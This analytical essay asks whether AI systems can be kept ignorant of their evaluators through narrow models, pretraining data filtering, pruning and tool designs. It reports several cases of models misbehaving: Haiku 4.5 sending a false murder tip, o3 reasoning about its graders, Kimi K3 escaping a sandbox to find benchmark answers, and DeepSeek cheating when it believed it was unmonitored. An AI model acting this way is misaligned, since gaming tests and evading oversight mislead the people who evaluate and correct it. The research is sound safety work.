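A language model can learn a norm along with the reasons for it. The Jerusalem Post reports that in Anthropic's experiments, training that combined stated principles with examples of good behaviour worked better than examples alone. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test that revealed the blackmail, according to heise.

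Haiku 4.5 is also the model that sent the false murder tip, so norms learned in this way do not cover every situation. Its instructions for that task forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Most people would have known without being told that they should not invent evidence in a murder case. Words are an imperfect way to control a model, but a narrow model cannot be controlled with words at all. It does need far fewer norms, since a protein-folding network never has to deal with a police form.

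Developers also lose written reasoning that they can read. Researchers read what OpenAI's o3 wrote before it answered and discovered that it was thinking about its graders. AlphaFold 2 leaves no such record, so when it makes a strange prediction, its developers can examine only numbers. The chess models that Shen and colleagues trained are a partial exception, because they write out possible continuations before choosing a move. A chess player can follow these, but the only reasons they can contain are more moves. Even a general model's written reasoning is incomplete, since the model may stop writing down a thought but keep acting on it.

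A narrow model will optimise whatever objective its developers wrote, so that objective needs to cover everything that matters. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists this among the difficulties of its own proposal, because explicit objectives usually leave out something that people care about. A general model may fill such a gap from what it knows about people.

### How much must a system know about what people want?

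Shah turned this difficulty into a broader argument in 2019. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what they want rules out half of the possibilities that remain. If the system starts with N equally likely behaviours and people would be happy with M of them, it needs

log₂(N / M) bits

Picking out one behaviour from 1,024 takes 10 bits of information. A general preference for actions with few side effects supplies only a few bits. A good idea of what someone wants supplies many more, but a system must understand people well to have one. Shah concluded that the most useful systems will contain human models, and that in many domains there is a limit to how useful a system without them can be.

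The system must also interpret its information correctly. Shah worried that a rule against side effects strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would stop the system from ever doing anything.

AlphaFold 2 needed a vast amount of information, almost all of it about proteins. Its developers could specify what they wanted with a short error formula and a few smaller terms. Shah accepted in 2021 that AlphaFold shows an AI can do some superhuman science without models of humans. The argument that an AI needs such models is stronger when the task is to design a medicine, which must also be safe, affordable and tolerable to take. Even then, laboratory instruments can measure some of these qualities and so supply a good part of the missing information.

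Suppose a transit planner must decide which of 40 possible lines a city should build. There are 2⁴⁰ possible networks, or about 1.1 trillion. If engineering and the budget rule out all but one in a million, they supply about 20 of the 40 bits needed to specify a network, and about a million networks are left. The choice among them depends on how far people will walk, whether they prefer a longer journey to a change of trains, and how the city weighs night-shift workers against office commuters.

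An objective such as "minimise the average journey time" would select a single network, so in a sense it supplies all 20 missing bits, but many of them would be wrong. The formula doesn't account for whether a passenger in a wheelchair can board, and the fastest network might leave out a poor district. The developer can add terms for these things if someone thinks of them. Records of how people travel would also help, but they would start to teach the planner about people.

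When users ask a personal assistant to book dinner with their mother on Friday, they don't say what she eats, how late is too late, what they can afford or which appointments can move. The answers vary between users and requests, so no developer could write them into an objective in advance. Shah's argument seems right here, and an assistant that knew nothing about people would be close to useless.

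For tasks in the middle, people can get round the argument by choosing among a system's outputs, which supplies some of the bits without the system having to contain them. A choice from eight designs supplies three bits. If each set of options divided the remaining networks evenly, the city's planners could supply the missing 20 bits in seven rounds. That is reasonable for a railway that will last a century, but too much work for booking a dinner. The method also keeps this information out of the system only if the developer does not train it on the choices.

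Shah's count has another limitation, which the police tip illustrates. Haiku had almost certainly read enough to know that people disapprove of false evidence, and it sent the tip anyway. A system can contain the right bits about what people want and still fail to act on them. Shah's argument explains why useful systems will tend to know a lot about people, but it gives no assurance that they will use the knowledge well. (Shah also doubted that developers could afford to build less useful systems, which is a separate, strategic objection.)

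### Close supervision teaches a model about its supervisors

In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah's opening position was that how much a system models people depends largely on its task, and much less on the source of its training feedback. On this view, a physics system would learn little about people even if they closely supervised its training.

Garrabrant replied by distinguishing feedback on a system's results from feedback on its reasoning. If supervisors reward only results, those results may have nothing to do with people. For example, the measured position of an atom is the same whoever measures it. If supervisors also judge the reasoning behind the results, their feedback reflects their own ideas of good reasoning, and a system trained on it will pick those ideas up. Closer oversight therefore makes it harder to keep a system ignorant of its evaluators.

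Shah had not appreciated this point before and accepted it. Shah guessed that supervising the reasoning of a physics system might multiply its information about people by 10, a figure Shah admitted to making up, and that the increase for a sales system might be 1%. The two guesses would be consistent if supervision added the same amount of information in both cases and the sales system started with 900 times as much. If the guesses are even roughly right, supervision reduces a model's ignorance about people most in the same technical fields where a developer could hope to have that ignorance.

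Without such supervision, a system has to discover how to reason by something like evolution, and it may arrive at methods that people cannot follow. Garrabrant regarded this as a different kind of risk from manipulation, was unsure which was greater, and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought the supervised approach far more likely to succeed. Shah agreed that a science system without human models would probably be safer while it was only somewhat more capable than people. At much higher levels of capability, Shah found it more frightening, because a system with its own goals would have reasons to learn about people and could do so quickly.

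Most of that last worry does not apply to a folding network with fixed weights. The conflict with oversight is also milder, because developers can check the network's results against laboratory measurements and don't need to reward its reasoning. They can inspect the finished network as closely as they like without teaching it anything, provided they don't train on what they find.

The conflict is harder to avoid in tasks like chip design, where engineers judge part of the work by eye. If they reward the model for layouts whose logic they can follow, the layouts will become easier to understand, but the model will also learn what engineers find reassuring, which will weaken their final review.

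### Ignorance of people does not prevent misuse

The dangers discussed so far come from the system itself. Someone can also deliberately misuse a model that works exactly as its developers intended, and this can happen even if the model has learned nothing about people. For example, a biological model can generate a sequence that could harm people without having learned what a person is.

The developers of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, tried to reduce this risk by leaving viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made the model worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them. That was the intended effect, but it presumably also made Evo 2 less useful to researchers seeking treatments for those viruses.

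Other developers have set different limits. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the developers of ESM3's open version filtered out viral sequences and certain dangerous agents, and that the AlphaFold 3 web server blocks predictions for some viral proteins. The Protein Set Transformer is itself a model of viruses, and its developers kept those that infect humans, about 0.2% of the viruses in its training data. They judged the risk to be low, partly because the share was so small. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes two more models whose training data include human pathogens. Their developers argue that the models are much less risky than Evo because they produce numerical summaries for analysis rather than new sequences.

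These measures fail in different ways. A block on a web server works only for people who use that server. Excluding data from training affects every copy of the model, but Evo 2's weights are public, so anyone able to retrain it could in principle add the data its developers withheld. When developers tried to delete hazardous knowledge from language models, modest retraining restored much of it. Knowledge that was never in the weights should be harder to add than suppressed knowledge is to restore, but this only raises the money and skill required and doesn't guarantee that nobody will add it.

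A chatbot can refuse a request whose wording reveals a harmful purpose, but a DNA model such as Evo 2 receives only letters of DNA, which look the same whether a vaccine researcher or someone planning harm typed them. On the other hand, Evo 2 is of little use to anyone who isn't already an expert, while a chatbot can explain a difficult subject to a beginner. Because a narrow biological model can't detect a user's intent, people have to prevent misuse in other ways, such as controlling access to the model or screening orders at DNA synthesis companies.

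## Can general pretraining be kept while knowledge of evaluators is removed?

Evo 2's developers left one group of viruses out of its otherwise very broad DNA training data. A developer could similarly keep most of a language model's general pretraining but leave out the text that teaches it about evaluators. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of such a model for metric gaming. But researchers have filtered out other subjects, including weapons, medicine and AI itself, and their results give some idea of what would happen.

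### How data filtering works

Data filtering means removing unwanted documents from a training set before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep language models from learning about biological threats. Their method had four steps:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, which gave the team a blocklist.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents passed this check and went straight into the training set.
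3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read each remaining document and estimated how likely it was to contain unwanted material. The team dropped documents that scored above a threshold.
4. The team made up the missing volume with other text and trained a new model from random weights.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the main training text. This removed a lot of harmless biology but let less of the unwanted material through.

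The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. On a version that hid the list of options and scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no visible loss of general knowledge or common sense.

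The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for all 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the best of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful subjects. If evaluator knowledge behaved the same way, a company could fine-tune a filtered model on its own task without accidentally restoring what the filter had kept out.

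But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a search tool can supply the missing text just as a prompt can.

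### A third of a small advantage

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. At a medium model size, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the share of the model's real advantage that survived was

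(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

Filtering removed a third of what the model knew, as far as this test could measure, though the model had not known much to begin with. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

The right filter was hard to choose. Chen and colleagues built six classifiers and compared them on artificial documents. A large language model following written instructions did best. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer therefore has to judge a filter by training a model on the filtered data rather than by how well the filter sorts examples.

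### Filtering single words

A document on another subject can contain a few sentences of unwanted material. Developers must then either remove the whole document, losing the rest of its text, or leave those sentences in the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the subject most closely related to medicine.

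They did this in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read a medical token but doesn't reward it for predicting that token. Removal also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. This makes some sentences harder to follow but leaves the model less to learn from.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect in computing power. Suppose a model trained on filtered data with a budget C predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller budget C′. The slowdown is then

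slowdown = C / C′

For the largest models, filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing individual tokens caused one of more than 7,000 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The models trained on token-filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their performance fell slightly in biology and did not fall noticeably in other subjects.

These results depend heavily on how accurate the labels are. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, but aggressive filtering also made the models worse at everything else.

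### How long does the ignorance last?

Two later papers give reasons to doubt that filtering is as durable as O'Brien and colleagues' attack suggests. *DETER* (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to about one billion weights. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the largest filtered model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. When the developers also trained the model during pretraining to predict medical text badly, it needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered one, which is still only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

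The gap between 100,000 and 305 million tokens probably comes in part from what each team measured. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict them better, without learning the facts it would need to answer an expert's questions. The models also differed in size and subject. Vocabulary and style might matter more for evaluator knowledge than for weapons knowledge, because recognising the style of a test is already part of the problem.

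*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the explanation for the resistance. It describes a change to some of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model that takes a single pass, requires no training and leaves the outputs unchanged. Afterwards, the unfiltered model responded more slowly to the fine-tuning attack than the strongly filtered one, even though its knowledge was the same as before. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, because how fast a model relearns a subject depends partly on how its weights are arranged.

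### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest model with published before-and-after figures is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026 as an upgrade of Kimi K3, an open model with nearly three trillion weights. During further training, the model had become steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material mixed into the text for mid-training, which follows the main part of pretraining, and into the tasks for reinforcement learning. The company removed this material from both stages and kept ordinary programming.

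Moonshot then tested the model on recently discovered flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model supplied. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The improvement over Kimi K3 was 47.7 percentage points with the cuts and 57.2 without them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

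One likely reason is that the cuts affected only the later training, so K3.1 Pro had inherited whatever Kimi K3 already knew. Another is that the ability to exploit a flaw in a program overlaps with the ability to find and fix it, which Moonshot wanted the model to have. A fact about a virus, by contrast, comes from a few specialised papers. A developer who removes the material that teaches a skill but trains hard on related skills may restore most of the removed skill.

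Constantin recounts that in August 2026, Kimi K3 gamed a benchmark by breaking out of an isolated test environment and finding the answers online. This required knowledge that the answers existed somewhere and the skill to get out. Moonshot's cuts targeted the skill, and the published figures don't show whether K3.1 Pro is less inclined to look for the answers.

### Removing text about AI

The closest existing experiment removed text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse when its training text describes AI systems behaving badly. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $40,000 at $2 an hour.

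One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative stories about other intelligent non-human characters. The blocklist removed 9.3% of the main training text, which the team replaced by repeating some of the rest. The other two models trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented news articles, research papers, film summaries and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents described AI systems that behave badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, AI systems that consider behaving badly and decide against it.

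The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios. The team held back the textbook scenarios to test whether any effect extended beyond the situations in the documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any training as a chat assistant.

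| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and the benefit extended to scenarios the examples did not cover. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The stories of bad behaviour had a modest effect that did not extend to the textbook scenarios.

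The differences shrank after the team trained all four models as chat assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on examples of good behaviour did so 9% of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training.

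Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout, with 15.2% misaligned choices after chat training compared with 13.2%. A developer could therefore apply this method to an existing model, whereas filtering requires retraining from scratch.

Neither method reduced general ability much. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 48% for the filtered one, and 45% to 47% for those trained on the good examples. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

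However, the experiment measured answers to multiple-choice questions, not metric gaming. No model had a reward to exploit, a grader to study or a tool to misuse, and Tice and colleagues say models of this size aren't capable enough for more realistic tests. Random guessing would give 50% misaligned choices, so the ordinary model's 45% suggests little preference either way.

The experiment's test also cannot distinguish a model that has become better disposed from one that has merely learned the expected answer, a problem Kumar and Garrabrant would have recognised. The stories of well-behaved AI taught the model which action people approve of, and the test asked it to choose between an action people approve of and one they don't, so both kinds of model would score well. The most effective treatment worked by adding information about what evaluators want, which is the opposite of evaluator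 ignorance.

The filtered model also had some knowledge of evaluators. The team kept basic facts about AI in its training data, did not remove text about how people judge one another, and added about a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that the models would be familiar with the test format.

### Can a filter catch knowledge of evaluators?

Several teams have suggested filtering out text that could help a model game its evaluation, but none of them tried it. Chen and colleagues proposed removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to cheat or scheme. Tice and colleagues think it may be useful to filter detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, since these could help the model detect when it is being monitored. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text about evaluation, including "honeypots", tests that offer a model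 a tempting chance to misbehave.

The comparison with weapons seems fair for facts of this kind. Descriptions of particular benchmarks, monitoring methods and testing organisations appear in a limited set of documents and use distinctive words. A blocklist of "Redwood Research" and a few thousand similar terms would probably have prevented most of the specific references that researchers found in o3's reasoning. The model's general knowledge and skills would hardly suffer, because few customers need an assistant that knows how laboratories test AI.

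The comparison fails for the broader knowledge of how people judge work. A model can learn this from exams, product reviews, school reports, job references and court rulings. It can also learn from a novel in which a clerk pads out a report because the manager reads only the summary. The story shows that some evaluators check length instead of content, but a blocklist would miss it because it contains no technical terms. A filter that removed every such text would remove a large part of literature, journalism and ordinary conversation. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that select high-quality text and found that, with enough computing power, a language model can do best with no filter. A developer who throws out a large share of the web should expect a less capable model.

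For many services, knowledge of evaluators is also the skill that customers want. Helping people write job applications requires knowledge of what employers look for, and helping them program requires knowledge of what a test checks. Knowledge of graders is more like Kimi's hacking ability than like virology, because it comes from the same training that makes the model useful.

### Piecing together what the filter removed

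Models can also learn a subject from traces of it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English web pages, a few of which quoted a sentence or two of French. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies in which language models inferred general facts from pieces of information scattered through their training data. It lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has rightly judged harmless.

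*Removing Information Content* gives a precise statement of what a perfect filter guarantees. If D is a random sample of unwanted documents, θ the weights of the trained model, and I the mutual information between them, then

I(D; θ) = 0

The weights contain no information about the particular documents the developer left out of training. But according to the paper, the model may still know about the subject, because the remaining text can support the same task. For example, a model that never reads a paper about AI graders can still read about driving examiners.

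Real filters also miss some unwanted text. Tice and colleagues' blocklist caught about 46 billion tokens. If a filter that size missed 1% as much, about 460 million tokens would remain. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to try to restore a model's knowledge of a whole subject, and Anthropic's researchers used at most 150 million tokens about reward hacking to make a model more inclined to game its reward. Both teams concentrated their text in a short period of training, which probably made it more effective. But a filter that catches 99% of unwanted text may still leave enough for a large model to learn from.

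Later training can also reintroduce knowledge of evaluators, as the Olmo and o3 checkpoints suggest. Besides the pretraining data, a developer would have to filter the example answers that a model imitates, but couldn't filter the reward, because the reward is information about the grader.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately put the missing biology in the prompt, and few ordinary requests would contain it. Information about evaluators, however, often appears in ordinary requests. A programming task may come with its tests, an essay question with its marking scheme, and a request for a business report with the name of the director who will read it. A filtered model that can read and reason could use this information much as the filtered biology models used the abstracts.

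Filtering might itself give a model a way to recognise tests. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, although they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. This is probably because they had learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. Test prompts might likewise be unfamiliar to a model that had never read about AI tests. If training rewarded different behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, the model could learn to behave differently on tests without any knowledge of what they are.

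### What a model loses by not knowing about cheating

Filtering has worked better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier attempts to make models less toxic by removing toxic text, which sometimes made the models easier to manipulate. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can keep it out, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and may be easier for a model to avoid if it understands what rudeness is. Metric gaming involves both knowledge and tendencies. A filter might keep a model from knowing which laboratory evaluates it, but a model that has never read about shortcuts can still learn to take them by trial and error.

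A model without the concept of cheating could be worse off if it finds by chance a way to make its program pass a test without doing the task, because it can't distinguish this from any other action that scored well. A model that has read about reward hacking can at least recognise what it has found, and its developers can train it to report such cases or instruct it not to exploit them.

Suspicion of evaluators can also restrain a model. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a prompted version of the language model DeepSeek V3.1 that nobody was monitoring it and gave it a chance to cheat. At first it cheated 16% of the time, but never in the scored responses where it doubted this claim. After training on invented documents, it almost always believed the claim and cheated 58% of the time. Removing a model's knowledge of hidden tests might have a similar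 effect, because the model would have less reason to suspect one.

This might make the model misbehave more often in use, but it would also make it misbehave more often in tests, where its developers could see the problem and address it. A developer who mainly wants accurate test results might accept that trade-off, but it would be a bad one for someone who planned to release the model without much testing.

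A developer who filtered out what can be filtered would probably get a model that knows little about AI laboratories and their methods but still knows a great deal about what impresses people. This might make some tests more reliable, but it would not make a language model as ignorant of its evaluators as AlphaFold 2 is. Even this partial result would depend on careful filtering, since *Open Technical Problems* cites one attempt, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, that had no useful effect.

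### Cutting a general model down

Another approach is to start with a trained general model and keep only what the task needs. Pruning deletes parts of a network, such as individual neurons, then briefly trains the rest to recover lost performance. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the outputs of a large one. Michaud and colleagues compared both methods with training from scratch, using next-token prediction in Python programs as the narrow task.

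To decide which neurons to delete, they scored each one by how much the model's error on Python would change without it:

s = |average error with the neuron − average error without it|

A language model has too many neurons to test one at a time, so Michaud and colleagues estimated each neuron's score from the slope of the error. They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and trained what was left on more Python. For a given final size and amount of Python, the pruned model predicted Python better than either a new model trained from scratch or one distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. They call this finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the settings of every model. The comparison also doesn't count Llama's general pretraining, which Meta had already done.

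After a moderate amount of further training, models with neurons deleted at random predicted Python just as accurately as models pruned by score. Knowledge of Python evidently isn't stored in a separate set of neurons. Each neuron contributes to many skills, so a pruned model may keep fragments of all of them. Michaud and colleagues did not measure how well their pruned models performed outside Python, so the experiment shows that pruning is an efficient way to make a model smaller but leaves open whether it makes the model's knowledge narrower.

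Researchers tested whether pruning removes an unwanted skill in tiny networks trained on two unrelated sets of parity puzzles. They pruned each network as far as they could while keeping one skill, then trained it briefly to see whether the other would return. In some networks it partly did. When they first trained the network on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero, the unwanted skill did not return at any level of pruning. In Llama, the same penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly less accurate, and deleting neurons and retraining without the penalty was more efficient overall. Nobody has shown that the penalty removes unwanted knowledge from a model of that size.

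Distillation is less efficient, but the new network begins with random weights, so it can learn only from the examples the developer chooses and the large model's answers to them. If the examples are protein sequences and the answers are coordinates, they can contain very little information about evaluators. If the examples are Python programs, they will include tests, comments and apologies to reviewers, just as they would if the new model were trained on Python from scratch. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues in which a new model was trained to imitate an older one whose developers had suppressed some of its knowledge. The new model had about as little of that knowledge as one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that those models had at most 500 million weights.

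Another method separates the knowledge during pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that steers what a model learns about one subject into a small group of its weights. The developer can delete those weights before release and keep a complete copy for trusted users. Using this method to remove knowledge of evaluators would have the same problem as filtering, because someone would still have to decide which text is about evaluators.

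### General models that call narrow tools

A developer can also leave the general model as it is and give it narrow models as tools. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot for a protein that binds to a certain molecule. The chatbot sends candidate sequences to a folding model, reads the results and writes a recommendation. The chatbot still has extensive knowledge of people, which the folding model lacks, and it controls both what goes into the folding model and what the customer sees.

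That control can undo most of the benefit. Suppose a narrow model proposes 1,000 molecules, and that on average one molecule in 1,000 is bad but looks good to chemists. If a program passes on one molecule at random, the chance that it is such a molecule is 0.1%. If a general model reads the whole list and picks whichever molecule the chemists will like best, it has something to find whenever the list contains at least one, and the chance of that is

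1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

The narrow model has no more knowledge of chemists than before. The general model supplies that knowledge, and the long list gives it the opportunity to choose a misleading molecule. The calculation assumes that the general model can recognise such a molecule and is disposed to choose it. Training on customers' ratings might encourage that disposition.

This can also happen in ways other than choosing among the outputs. The general model could keep calling the tool until it gets an impressive result, and mention only the last attempt. It could describe a doubtful prediction confidently. It could also exploit the tool itself, since a few hundred calls to a folding model would be enough for the kind of search that Wicky and colleagues ran against AlphaFold 2.

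The closest experiment to this design is O'Brien and colleagues' test with the abstracts, in which a model that lacked the relevant knowledge gained it when someone gave it a document. This design instead lets a model that has the knowledge use one that lacks it. In both cases, the system can act on information held in any of its parts, provided the parts can pass it on.

Keeping knowledge of evaluators out of one part of a system protects the whole only if the part that has this knowledge can't influence the result. AlphaGeometry2 comes close to this, because its language model only makes suggestions and its symbolic engine does the proving. Even a language model with complete knowledge of mathematicians could not get the engine to accept an invalid proof. But that protection comes from the engine's exactness, not its lack of knowledge about people. A learned tool such as AlphaFold 2 has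 just as little knowledge of people, and some inputs can still cause it to produce wrong predictions.

A narrow model can be more useful as a check on a general one than as its assistant. If a chatbot proposes a protein and a separate folding model predicts that it will fold, that prediction is useful evidence because the folding model has no information about which result would suit the chatbot or the customer. The developer must keep the folding model's scores out of the chatbot's training and limit how often the chatbot can query it. Otherwise the chatbot will learn which mistakes the folding model makes. The developer should also freeze the folding model's weights, because training the whole system at once on customers' ratings would begin to teach the folding model about customers too.

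O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model's ability to use information from its prompt can help a company that controls access to its model. The company could filter a sensitive subject out of the training data, keep the facts in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. A developer could treat some knowledge of evaluators the same way. A filtered writing assistant might receive an examiner's marking guide when a teacher asks it to explain a grade, but not when it writes an answer that the examiner will mark.

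The protein service is safest when the chatbot has very little to decide. The chatbot turns the customer's request into a valid input. A fixed program then runs the narrow models, selects candidates by a published rule, and sends them directly to the laboratory. The chatbot can explain the results to the customer after the measurements are in.

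## When is the safety gain worth the loss in competitiveness?

A developer should choose the narrow model when it prevents more expected harm than it costs in lost value. Let p_g be the probability that a service built on a general model causes a serious accident in a given year, and p_n the same probability for the narrow model. Let H be the size of the harm, and V the value lost each year by using the narrow model. The narrow model is the better choice when

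(p_g − p_n) · H > V

V combines any loss in quality with any extra cost, so it is negative if the narrow model is better or cheaper overall. The fall in probability should include every way the narrow model is safer, including both its lack of general skills and its ignorance of evaluators. It should also account for any new dangers, such as an objective that leaves out something people care about. To judge a third option, such as a general model trained on filtered text, a developer can add its expected harm to the value it loses and compare that total with the totals for the other two options.

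Suppose an accident would cost 500 units, where a unit might be a million dollars. The general model has a 2% chance of causing one each year and the narrow model has a 1.2% chance, but the narrow model produces 1.5 units less value a year than the general model.

- Expected harm with the general model: 2% × 500 = 10 units
- Expected harm with the narrow model: 1.2% × 500 = 6 units
- Harm prevented: 10 − 6 = 4 units
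- Net gain after subtracting the lost value: 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 units

The narrow model is worth choosing if it lowers the yearly risk by more than V/H, which is 0.3 percentage points in this case, so the developer doesn't need to know both probabilities exactly. But even whether the reduction is that large is hard to establish from accident records. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 1.2% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need records covering about 3,900 years of operation for each kind of model. A single service will never produce that much data, so developers have to estimate the difference from tests, near misses and arguments about how each model could fail.

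### When users leave for a rival

The calculation changes if some users leave the weaker service for a competitor. Suppose 70% of users move to a rival whose general model has a 2.5% yearly risk. Assume that each company's expected harm is proportional to its share of users, and that the rival's service is as useful as the developer's own general model would have been.

The 30% who stay get the benefit calculated above, which contributes 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 units. The 70% who leave lose no value, but they face a risk of 2.5% instead of the 2% they would have faced with the developer's general model. That adds 0.7 × 0.5% × 500 = 1.75 units of expected harm. The net result is a loss of 1.75 − 0.75 = 1.0 unit.

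If s is the share of users who leave and r is the rival's risk, then

net gain = (1 − s) · [(p_g − p_n) · H − V] − s · (r − p_g) · H

| Share of users who leave | Average yearly risk across all users | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.85% | 0 |
| 70% | 2.1% | −1.0 |
| 90% | 2.4% | −2.0 |

A large possible harm, H, does not by itself make the narrow model worth choosing, because a larger H also increases the harm from users who switch. Once more than about 62% of users leave, the average risk is above the original 2%, and the narrow model makes things worse however large H is.

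This argument depends on the rival being more dangerous. If its risk were also 2%, the narrow model would still improve safety for as long as anyone used it. Every developer has a reason to believe that its rivals are more dangerous, and when two developers each believe this of the other, at least one of them is wrong. A developer who uses the argument to justify a general model should therefore have some evidence about the rival's risk.

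The calculation also includes harm to everyone, whereas a company mostly considers its own costs. If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm from any accident, the narrow model saves it 0.4 units and costs it 1.5, so it will choose the general model even if no users would leave. The narrow model would make commercial sense only if the developer had to bear at least 37.5% of the harm.

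### A system that knows only science

The most ambitious version of the narrow approach would train a very capable AI only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use tools that reveal its reasoning to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this "STEM AI" and assessed it in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020).

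Hubinger separated two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build a system in the proposed way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. In the decision rule above, a failure of either kind raises V or drives users to rivals.

Hubinger left open whether narrow models would be competitive to train, because that depended on how hard scientific problems would be for machine learning compared with language. The evidence since then is mixed. Specialist models still lead in protein structure, and a geometry model trained from scratch matched a pretrained one, but general models now lead in research mathematics.

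Performance competitiveness was one of the biggest problems with STEM AI, because a system confined to science can't do most of what people want AI to do. Yet Hubinger thought that solving problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could bring larger economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI, and might help cure major illnesses. Someone who wants advanced AI mainly for such benefits could find STEM AI a perfectly acceptable substitute.

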